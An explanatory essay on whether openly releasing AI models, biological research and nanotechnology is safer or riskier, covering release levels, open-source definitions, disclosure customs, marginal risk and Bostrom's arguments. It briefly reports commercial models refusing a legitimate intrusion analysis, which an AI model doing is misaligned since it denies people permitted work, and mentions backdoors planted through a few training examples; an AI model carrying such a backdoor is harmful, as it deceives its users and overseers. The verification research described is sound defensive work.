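# Is Open Development of Transformative Technologies Safer or Riskier?

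## What openness means and what is at stake

Open development means publishing some part of a technology, whether that is the findings behind it, the methods, the data, the code or, for AI, the trained model. This is ordinary practice in most of science and much of software. The dispute is about transformative technologies, meaning those whose effects on society could rival those of the industrial revolution, such as advanced AI or engineered biology. Some people think these technologies are safer when many outsiders can inspect and use them, while others think publication makes dangerous tools available to anyone who wants them.

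In practice, the question comes up when a laboratory or company must decide whether to make its work public, such as a paper on how a virus spreads or a file containing a trained AI model. Would the release help people who would use the work well more than people who would do harm? If it turned out badly, could anyone take the work back?

### What a developer can open

Openness involves more than one decision. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) separated technical information about AI (papers, data, source code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on an ethics board), and then divided the technical information further. A developer could publish the code that defines what a system optimises for, so the public can judge the aim, and withhold the code that does the optimising.

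The main components of these technologies are findings, methods, source code, data, weights, safety techniques and test results. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training and uses to turn an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without paying for the training. Safety techniques make a system behave as intended or contain it, and test results include what evaluators found when they tested it for dangerous abilities.

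Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, shows that a developer can release these pieces separately. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that a fully open developer publishes: weights, data, code, training recipes and "values", meaning the written charter that guides the model's behaviour. The weights are in one set of online repositories, the code is in more than a dozen others, and the datasets are in a third group with their own licences. The team also described how it tested whether the models would help with weapons, hacking and disinformation. The team could have withheld any of these. According to the paper, even the strongest openly released models typically come as weights alone. Even with Apertus, users must accept an acceptable use policy before downloading the models.

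In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, "type H", which they said differed substantially in sequence from the seven known types and resisted the existing antitoxins. With the journal's agreement, they withheld the genetic sequence because it would have made the toxin easier to obtain. According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, other laboratories later received strains of the organism, and their results contradicted both claims. Without the sequence, outsiders had not been able to check the claims easily.

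The components also differ in what they give a reader. A finding may establish only that something is possible. Smith and Sandbrink (2022) point out in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* that a detailed laboratory protocol can replace some of the tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, that a procedure would otherwise require.

### From secret to fully open

Developers have several options between keeping an AI system secret and releasing it as a public file. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. One is staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups over time. The table below follows a similar seven-step scale from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

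| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model by further training, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
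| Open-weight | Download the model and run it on their own machines | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer made it, subject to limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this without restrictions on use | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

People usually call everything in the first four rows "closed", so a closed model may still have millions of users. Its developer provides what is called structured access, which means people use the model through a route that the developer can monitor, limit or withdraw.

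Biologists have built similar routes. Britain's Clinical Practice Research Datalink, one of the examples Smith and Sandbrink give, holds patient records from general practices and releases them only to researchers whose identity, funding and study plan have passed a review. Under a stricter arrangement, "code only access", researchers send in their analysis and never see the data. For biological AI tools, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes tiers of access that tighten with the risk of the tool. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit.)

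*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy" and says the benefits and risks of a release depend on which combination of components is released. The lower rows of the table include strong, recent systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

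### Why "open-weight" does not mean "open source"

The settled meaning of "open source" in software is that the licence lets anyone inspect, change and redistribute the source code. Many people also call any downloadable model "open source", but the term fits model weights badly because training produces them and they reveal little about the data and code used.

The Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source software licences, has written a definition for AI. Users must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Since the freedom to modify is worth little without the materials, the developer must also supply three things:

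- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item does not require releasing the raw data. A developer that trained a medical model on records it is not allowed to share can still comply if it describes where the records came from and how it selected, labelled and processed them. But weights on their own do not qualify. The Open Source Initiative reserves even the phrase "open source weights" for weights that come with the corresponding code and data information. In January 2025 the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open-source network, listed OLMo as an example of open-source AI and noted that Llama and Mixtral, two popular downloadable model families, do not comply.

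White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) complain in *The Model Openness Framework* that "open" has come to cover two different things. Their framework, from the Linux Foundation, separates *completeness*, which is how much of the work the developer releases, from *openness*, which is whether the licences permit free use. It sorts 17 components into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", covers the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and checkpoints saved during training. A release does not qualify for a class if any required component carries a restrictive licence. The developers of BLOOM published a great deal, but the model counts only as "source-available" because its licence limits what users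 may do.

The two standards have different requirements. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires training code, which a Class III model can lack, but it doesn't require the raw data needed for Class I. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "open" in an announcement which parts of a model were released or on what terms.

Which parts of a model need to be open depends on what people want to do with it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that people need a model's weights to run or alter it, that training data helps them scrutinise it, and that they need nearly every component to replicate it. Disclosure has not improved steadily. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) cites a regular index of developers' transparency that recorded improvements in 2024 and renewed declines in 2025.

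Even a complete release does not let outsiders prove that the published weights came from the published data. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. Someone who follows a published recipe exactly will therefore end up with slightly different weights. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) worry that the lack of proof leaves room for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a developer can plant with only a few training examples. They therefore trained a model with every operation in a fixed order, so that anyone can replay a single step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. The model is small, with 1.6 billion parameters compared with 70 billion for the larger Apertus model.

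### Irreversibility, dual use and existential stakes

The owner of a hosted model can patch it, restrict it or switch it off, but nobody can do that to copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. Hosting platforms can take a file down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can get a copy from someone who kept one. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

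Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Waiting therefore keeps both options available as long as the weights stay secret, which they may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A rival may also publish an equivalent model, in which case the first developer's restraint achieves little.

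Published information can become more dangerous over time. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* treats the 2005 publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus as a landmark case. The tools for building a virus from a published genome have since become easier to get. Publishing such information therefore involves a judgement about future tools as well as present ones.

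The genome is also dual use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Nearly all the hard cases are dual use. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an account of how a common drug works, which looks harmless but could help someone alter a pathogen to resist the drug. Alarming results can also be useful. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations added one gene to the mousepox virus and found that the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics thought the result gave weapon-makers a hint. Other experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

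Lists of dangerous research cover only part of this. The US rules in force when Smith and Sandbrink wrote applied to 15 agents and toxins, and only at federally funded institutions.

The offence-defence balance describes whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more, and it depends partly on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues consider a finding that is easy to rediscover. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated groups, they probably have it already, so publication mostly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may never have made the finding alone, so publication could help them.

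Transformative technologies differ from others in how bad the worst case could be. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People have learned to live with fires, car accidents and epidemics largely by trial and error, limiting the damage when something goes wrong and doing better next time. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for existential risks, because it depends on someone surviving the first large error and being able to learn from it.

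Small risks can add up over a long series of releases. Suppose, for illustration, that each release carried an independent 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster through *n* releases would be 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 90 per cent after ten and 37 per cent after a hundred. Each release might look acceptable by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, while the total risk grows.

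This reasoning should not be applied to everything labelled hazardous. Lewis and colleagues judged the worst case for toxin H to be a new weapon of terror, which is terrible but survivable for humanity, whereas a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. The reasoning also does not automatically favour secrecy. Bostrom's wording could cover a permanent tyranny as well as an extinction, and Krakovna recorded a fear that a single company might control advanced AI and decide its values. Withholding a technology also leaves in place any dangers it might have removed.

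### Three customs of computer security

Security researchers face a smaller version of this choice whenever they find a vulnerability, a flaw that could let an attacker into a system. A public warning reaches users and attackers at the same time. Three customs have developed in response, and debates about AI and biology often use their names.

Under *no disclosure*, the finder of a flaw and the software's maker keep everything about it private, sometimes by contract. Makers sometimes prefer this because it protects trade secrets, according to *Disclosure Choices* by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps to handle reports of software flaws. Under *full disclosure*, the finder publishes everything, including the "proof of concept", a working demonstration of the flaw. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and then tells the public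 after a set time. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* also describes a limited form of disclosure, in which the finder announces the flaw but holds back technical details to slow attackers until users have the fix.

The case for coordinating disclosure begins with the fact that makers are not the only ones who can find flaws in their products, as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* observes. Attackers may therefore discover a flaw even if the maker stays silent. But publishing the flaw before a fix exists can leave users aware of a problem they cannot solve.

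Other fields have used similar arrangements. American law has restricted information on nuclear weapons by default since 1946, and a US advisory board at first recommended against publishing two papers on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. The toxin H papers were in effect a limited disclosure. The journal agreed to withhold the toxin's sequence because no antitoxin existed yet. But the software custom assumes that the people told about a problem can fix it, and withholding the sequence reduced the number of research groups that could work on an antitoxin.

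## The case that openness is safer

People who think openness is safer usually argue from experience with software, where published code now supports most of the internet. A recent statement of their case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026 that Microsoft coordinated. It urges the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Its safety argument comes down to four premises, to which a fifth has to be added:

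1. Many examiners find flaws sooner than a few. Open models let a "broad community of researchers and developers" study how a model behaves, find its weaknesses and build safeguards.
2. Defenders need tools equal to the attackers'. When attackers use advanced AI, defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities".
3. Closed systems can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".
4. A few closed providers are "single points of failure", because a breach or mistake at one of them affects everyone who relies on it.
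5. Attackers gain less from a release than defenders and the public do.

The conclusion depends on the fifth premise, which the letter never states outright. The first four describe benefits of openness, but a release could bring all of them and still help attackers more.

### From secret ciphers to many eyes

The oldest form of this argument comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system must not need secrecy and must cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. In the modern version, security must lie only in the choice of key, the short secret that sender and receiver share (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). The mathematician Claude Shannon later told designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system".

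An army that loses a cipher machine in battle can change its keys the same day. If its security depended on nobody knowing how the machine worked, it would have to replace every machine. Petitcolas extends this to any security system, arguing that every secret is a potential source of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and those should be easy to replace.

Kerckhoffs said that armies should design their ciphers as if the enemy had a copy, not that they should publish them. The case for publishing also depends on the claim that outsiders will notice weaknesses the inventors missed. His principle also assumes a secret key. An open-weight model has nothing like one, because users can download and alter the file that contains its built-in safeguards. Kerckhoffs was concerned with what an enemy learns about a defence, whereas much of the worry about AI and biology is about what someone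 could do with the published model or research itself.

The best-known version of the claim about outsiders comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who studied how Linus Torvalds and thousands of volunteers built the Linux operating system. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and called this Linus's Law. More fully, he argued that a large enough group of testers and co-developers will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

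Raymond gave several reasons why this should work. Each new user runs the software slightly differently, which exposes different faults. People hunting for bugs have to report to a coordinator but hardly need to coordinate with each other, so adding more of them doesn't slow the work much. The volunteers also select themselves, and someone who has bothered to learn how a program works and write a fix probably has something useful to offer.

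Adding examiners can greatly raise the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose each examiner independently has a 2 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of *n* examiners finds it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18 per cent for ten examiners and 87 per cent for a hundred. This calculation holds only if the examiners are independent. A hundred people with the same training may all miss the same flaw, which is why Raymond stressed that examiners bring different tools and habits.

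His evidence was mostly the success of Linux itself. If the law were false, he argued, a system that complex, changed by so many people, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. That inference is reasonable for ordinary bugs in a project that many people cared about. It is less reasonable for security flaws, because some of the people looking are attackers, who also find more flaws when more of them look and who keep quiet about what they find.

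### Open nanotechnology

People soon applied the argument to molecular nanotechnology, where the stakes were much higher. This is the idea, which the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in 1986, of building things molecule by molecule with tiny programmable machines called assemblers. The worst imagined accident was "grey goo", in which machines that copy themselves consume the living world. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes the field, coined the term "open source" in February 1998, according to *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology* (2006).

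Bryan Bruns, a sociologist associated with the institute, asked whether nanotechnology should develop in the same way. The institute filed his call for comments on a draft under "safety-through-openness" on its website. His abstract in *Ask Nanodot* concluded that the net effect of open sourcing would be "to enhance safety". He presented the work at a Foresight conference in November 2000 and published a fuller version in 2001. The conference abstract, *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology Research and Development*, cites Raymond's book for its principles and Drexler's for the technology.

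Bruns made three assumptions that he thought most people in the field accepted: good design could make nanotechnology safe in ordinary use, nobody could keep it secret for long, and the world would need defences against nanoweapons. On those assumptions, he argued, open designs would let outsiders check that safety features were present, and a large community would respond faster to failures nobody had predicted. Licences could require users to follow safety guidelines, so that the best available tools would have safety built in. Openness would also bring more people into the design of "active shields", a proposed defence against hostile machines that would work like an immune system.

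He acknowledged that publishing designs might spread the technology faster and to more people, and might make safety features easier to remove. To make removal difficult, he suggested that a machine could need an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature, or take every instruction from an outside computer, so that anyone who wanted to misuse it would have to redesign it. He also proposed keeping the applications open while the assembler's internal workings might stay closed.

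The argument depends mostly on the assumption that secrecy would fail. If dangerous actors will get the technology anyway, withholding it gives no permanent protection, and the remaining question is who will be ready when they do. But Bruns granted that openness could help them get it sooner, which matters if the shields take longer to build than the weapons. Assuming advanced artificial intelligence was not available, he expected development to take decades and misuse to require rare expertise. He said it was far too early to know whether the software analogy would hold for the shields. Nobody had an assembler to test any of this on. When the draft appeared, Gunderson wrote in *Open-Sourcing Nanotechnology* that the safety claim "deserves further scrutiny".

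### The letter of July 2026

The 2026 letter makes much the same argument about existing AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter was prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

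Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. The safety case takes up two paragraphs, in which they concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that policy should respond to demonstrated harms rather than assume closed systems are safer. They hedge their main claims, saying that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They cite no studies, and their only example of an attack is a cyberattack. They don't mention biology, where a defence can take much longer to make than a software patch.

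Some signatories have since put the point about defenders more strongly. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, wrote that defenders must be able to inspect, test and adapt the systems they depend on. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched an alliance of companies to promote open AI for security. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asked governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had just used open models in this way, to analyse an intrusion after commercial closed models refused the job. But the alliance's launch post said the world needs both open and closed models, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

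Nvidia's copy of the letter lists the original 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed on the first day (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), but OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. The total reached 77 by 27 July (PPC Land) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A later version on Microsoft's site has about 270 names, but Anthropic is still not listed.

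Many of the signatories stand to make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, so every additional model can add to its sales, as Axios pointed out. Start-ups can build products on a free model without paying a rival for access. In the letter, they also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Closed developers complain that distillation lets competitors copy their work cheaply.

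The companies on the other side have interests too. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect that business. OpenAI and Google have a similar business and signed anyway. That left Anthropic "alone in defending the business model" that all three depend on, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which are true.

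Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that he opposed a ban and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control. He rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely" and wanted to settle the matter through mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release. The letter hedges enough that it nearly concedes the question is open.

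### What does a release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the fifth premise, that attackers gain relatively little, its most careful treatment in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that a model's ability to do something harmful does not by itself count against releasing it, because the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk the model adds beyond that of existing technology. For example, an open model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so might a web search.

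To estimate it, they proposed six steps. An analyst should:

- describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
- establish how much of this risk exists without open models;
- establish what defences already exist;
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
- ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

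Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from scam emails to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies did not show, on their own, that open models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues were careful to say that this did not make the studies wrong.

When they applied the method to two cases, they got opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that search software for vulnerabilities, since attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for nonconsensual sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, the models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, and people had already been harmed. So the marginal-risk argument does not always favour release, even when it is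 applied by people who see large benefits in openness.

The answer also depends on what the open model is compared with. A policy brief that preceded the paper proposed measuring the risk against either closed models or older technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). An open model can add a lot of risk compared with a search engine, but very little compared with a closed model whose safeguards users can easily get around.

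The specific conclusions from 2024 are now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had used open models to automate the search for vulnerabilities, and their low estimate of the risk assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that by early 2026 AI agents could find previously unknown flaws, and that several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Assessors can still use the six steps, but they need to repeat them as models improve.

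Bengio and colleagues also warn that judging each release by its marginal risk can miss the build-up of small risks. One reason is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a government permits any release that adds no more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack, compared with what is already public. After twenty releases, the chance could be ten points higher, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added almost nothing.

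Measuring every release from a fixed date would show how risk accumulates, but it would also hold the twentieth developer responsible for the risk added by the previous nineteen. Marginal risk is the better measure for a developer judging what its own restraint would achieve, and total risk is better for a government judging how much danger the public faces. A supporter of openness can fairly reply that defences accumulate too, so total risk need not rise if defenders put the new tools to use fast enough.

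Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or account for the harm of withholding a model, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They left out scenarios in which AI systems take control. These gaps are serious for a transformative technology, whose worst outcomes may have no precedent.

### Which premises are empirical

Whether many examiners find flaws sooner is an empirical question, and safety also depends on how soon users receive a fix. Bengio and colleagues say only that wider study of a model makes discovery more likely, "though this is not guaranteed". The claim about defenders' tools is also empirical and may hold more in some fields than others, since a defender with an excellent model may still need years to produce a vaccine.

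Almost by definition, outsiders cannot detect some failures of closed systems. The empirical questions are how much they would catch if they had the weights, and whether structured access would let them catch the same things. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers' filters can block some research, and that results are hard to reproduce because these developers retire models. Some studies would need the training data as well as the weights.

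The worry about single points of failure is partly empirical. Kapoor and colleagues compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that endangered computers everywhere because so many used processors with the same weaknesses. Openness helps only if people adapt their models in different ways, since a popular open model that everyone copies unchanged would spread its flaws just as widely. The objection to letting a few actors control critical technology is also a judgement about power, so measuring failure rates would not settle it. The fifth premise, that attackers gain less than everyone else, is entirely empirical and has to be tested separately for each technology, and again as the technology improves.

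## The case that openness is riskier

People who think openness is riskier can accept that outside examiners find flaws and that defenders need good tools. They dispute the claim that attackers gain less than everyone else, at least for a few technologies whose misuse could kill very large numbers of people. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some capabilities would let a few people do mass harm.
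2. For some of these, no defence would be ready in time.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. One developer is enough to release something, whatever the others decide.

If all four hold for a technology, developers have a strong reason to keep it from the public, and a reason to make sure that other developers do the same. But withholding it helps only if that stops dangerous people from getting the capability or delays them until someone has built a defence. Bruns's case for open nanotechnology rested on the assumption that secrecy would fail.

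### Bill Joy's proposal to give up knowledge

Bill Joy had no general objection to sharing. As a student he sent his software to other computer users, and that work grew into Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system. He later co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he was its chief scientist when he warned readers of *Wired* magazine about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000).

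Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large programmes. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He also worried that an engineered organism or a tiny machine, unlike a bomb, might copy itself, so a small group or a single laboratory accident could cause enormous damage.

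Joy did not expect defences to solve this. Drexler had proposed "active shields", and Bruns later hoped open development would help people build them. Joy objected that Drexler's shield might attack the living world it was meant to protect, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He said genetic engineering raised similar difficulties, but did not explain why a vaccine, for example, would be as dangerous as the virus it protects against.

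Joy therefore proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This goes well beyond closed development, since a company that keeps a dangerous AI model's weights secret has still built the model. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. By his account, the United States recognised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. The same reasoning applies to publication, which lets later developers use a discovery without repeating most of the work behind it.

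The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union joined it and ran a large secret programme anyway. Joy acknowledged that compliance with limits on knowledge would be hard to check, since the same laboratories and companies would do both permitted and forbidden work. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and scientists willing to report violations. Such limits would thus require laboratories to be more open to inspectors than they are now, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

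*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published a month later, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring earlier thinking on the subject. Joy's timetable for nanotechnology was wrong, as he thought a breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. But his argument about cheap copying does not depend on assemblers.

### The urn of inventions

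In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) made the argument more precise by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck.

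Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, but in this scenario a piece of glass, some metal and a battery would have been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing related work. Telling them why would have spread the secret, but few would have listened without a reason. Even with a government ban, students would have guessed the reason, employees would have leaked it and foreign scientists would have discovered it themselves.

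The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious collective problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He claimed that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

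Bostrom described four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table is an inference from his examples and not part of his scheme.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | What publication could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes", a bomb almost anyone can make | A few people among millions want to cause destruction | Puts the means in more hands |
| 2a | "Safe first strike", nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack can wipe out | Powerful states have reasons to attack first | Less, since such states can do their own research |
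| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | May spread the harmful practice, but also knowledge of the harm |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that destroys the planet | Well-meaning people miscalculate | Lets outsiders check the calculation |

The case against openness therefore applies mainly to technologies like easy nukes. Secrecy can increase the risk of accidents. In a secret 1954 test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Wider review might have caught the mistake, though it would also have shown more people how to build the bomb.

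Bostrom called censorship "at best a stopgap measure", even in his hypothetical case where nuclear weapons are easy to make. But a delay can still be valuable if people use it well. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the dangers or soon after them.

He also had a reason to doubt half-measures. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation with a future weapon. Suppose the number could be anywhere from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Halving the number of such people would cover only about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30), and so would cut the risk by about 5 per cent. Controls that kept the weapon from half of those who would misuse it would have the same small effect. To cut the risk by half, controls would have to cover three of the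 six steps, which means keeping the weapon from 999 in every 1,000 of those people.

### The surveillance objection

Bostrom doubted that secrecy would hold, so he considered how to protect the world once a secret was out. For a technology like easy nukes, he thought this would require policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt in advance, and perhaps a global authority that could make every state take part. He imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings, and officers would step in when something looked suspicious. He calculated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

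The obvious objection is that such a system would itself be dangerous. A government that could see every meeting could break up any opposition, and a bad world government might last indefinitely because no rival would be left to show that life could be better. Bostrom raised these points himself and did not conclude whether the protection would be worth the risk. He suggested requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use the system. He also argued that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

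A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that critics misread Bostrom, who says mass surveillance would be necessary only if a particular kind of black ball appeared. He did not recommend the Panopticon for the world as it is, but he argued that surveillance takes years to build, while a new danger might give only days of warning, so the world might need the system before it knew of any black ball. The critics' objection therefore still has force. Bostrom also counted institutional designs among the inventions that could be black balls, and surveillance that made tyranny permanent would be a good candidate.

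Someone who fears both outcomes has a reason to restrict a few tools early. Bostrom's example was DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order. A small number of closely monitored companies could provide it as a service, so fewer people would own the machines. This would inconvenience some biologists but would not require monitoring the whole population.

### One release is enough

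The fourth premise also has a mathematical form. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, with some error. If the step is harmful, it still happens if just one agent overestimates its value enough to take it. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value the more agents there are. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

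Suppose 20 careful, well-meaning groups could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that at least one group releases is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With five groups it would be about 23 per cent, and with a hundred it would be over 99 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. AI developers read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so their errors probably overlap. If all 20 always reached the same judgement, the chance of a release would be only 5 per cent; with partial overlap, it would be between 5 and 64 per cent. But the example leaves out profit and rivalry, which could lead a developer to release a model it knows to be risky.

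The hydrogen bomb is a partial real-world example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

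Giving every group a veto would produce the opposite error. If 20 reviewers must all approve a useful paper, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that someone blocks it is again 64 per cent. A majority vote avoids both errors in theory. With the same numbers, the chance that 11 or more of the 20 are wrong is less than one in a billion, though shared mistakes would make it much higher in practice. Voters also need to know what they are voting on, which raises Szilard's difficulty again of explaining a secret without spreading it.

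Groups that cannot consult each other can still allow for the curse by acting only when the estimated benefit clears a safety margin. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best margin for a simple case in which the true values of possible steps vary about as much as the errors in estimating them. With two groups, each should act only if the estimated benefit is at least 0.54 times the typical error. With four, the estimated benefit should be at least as large as the typical error. Their broader advice, the "principle of conformity", is to become less willing to act alone, for example by deferring to laws or a vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until a conference could agree on safety guidelines.

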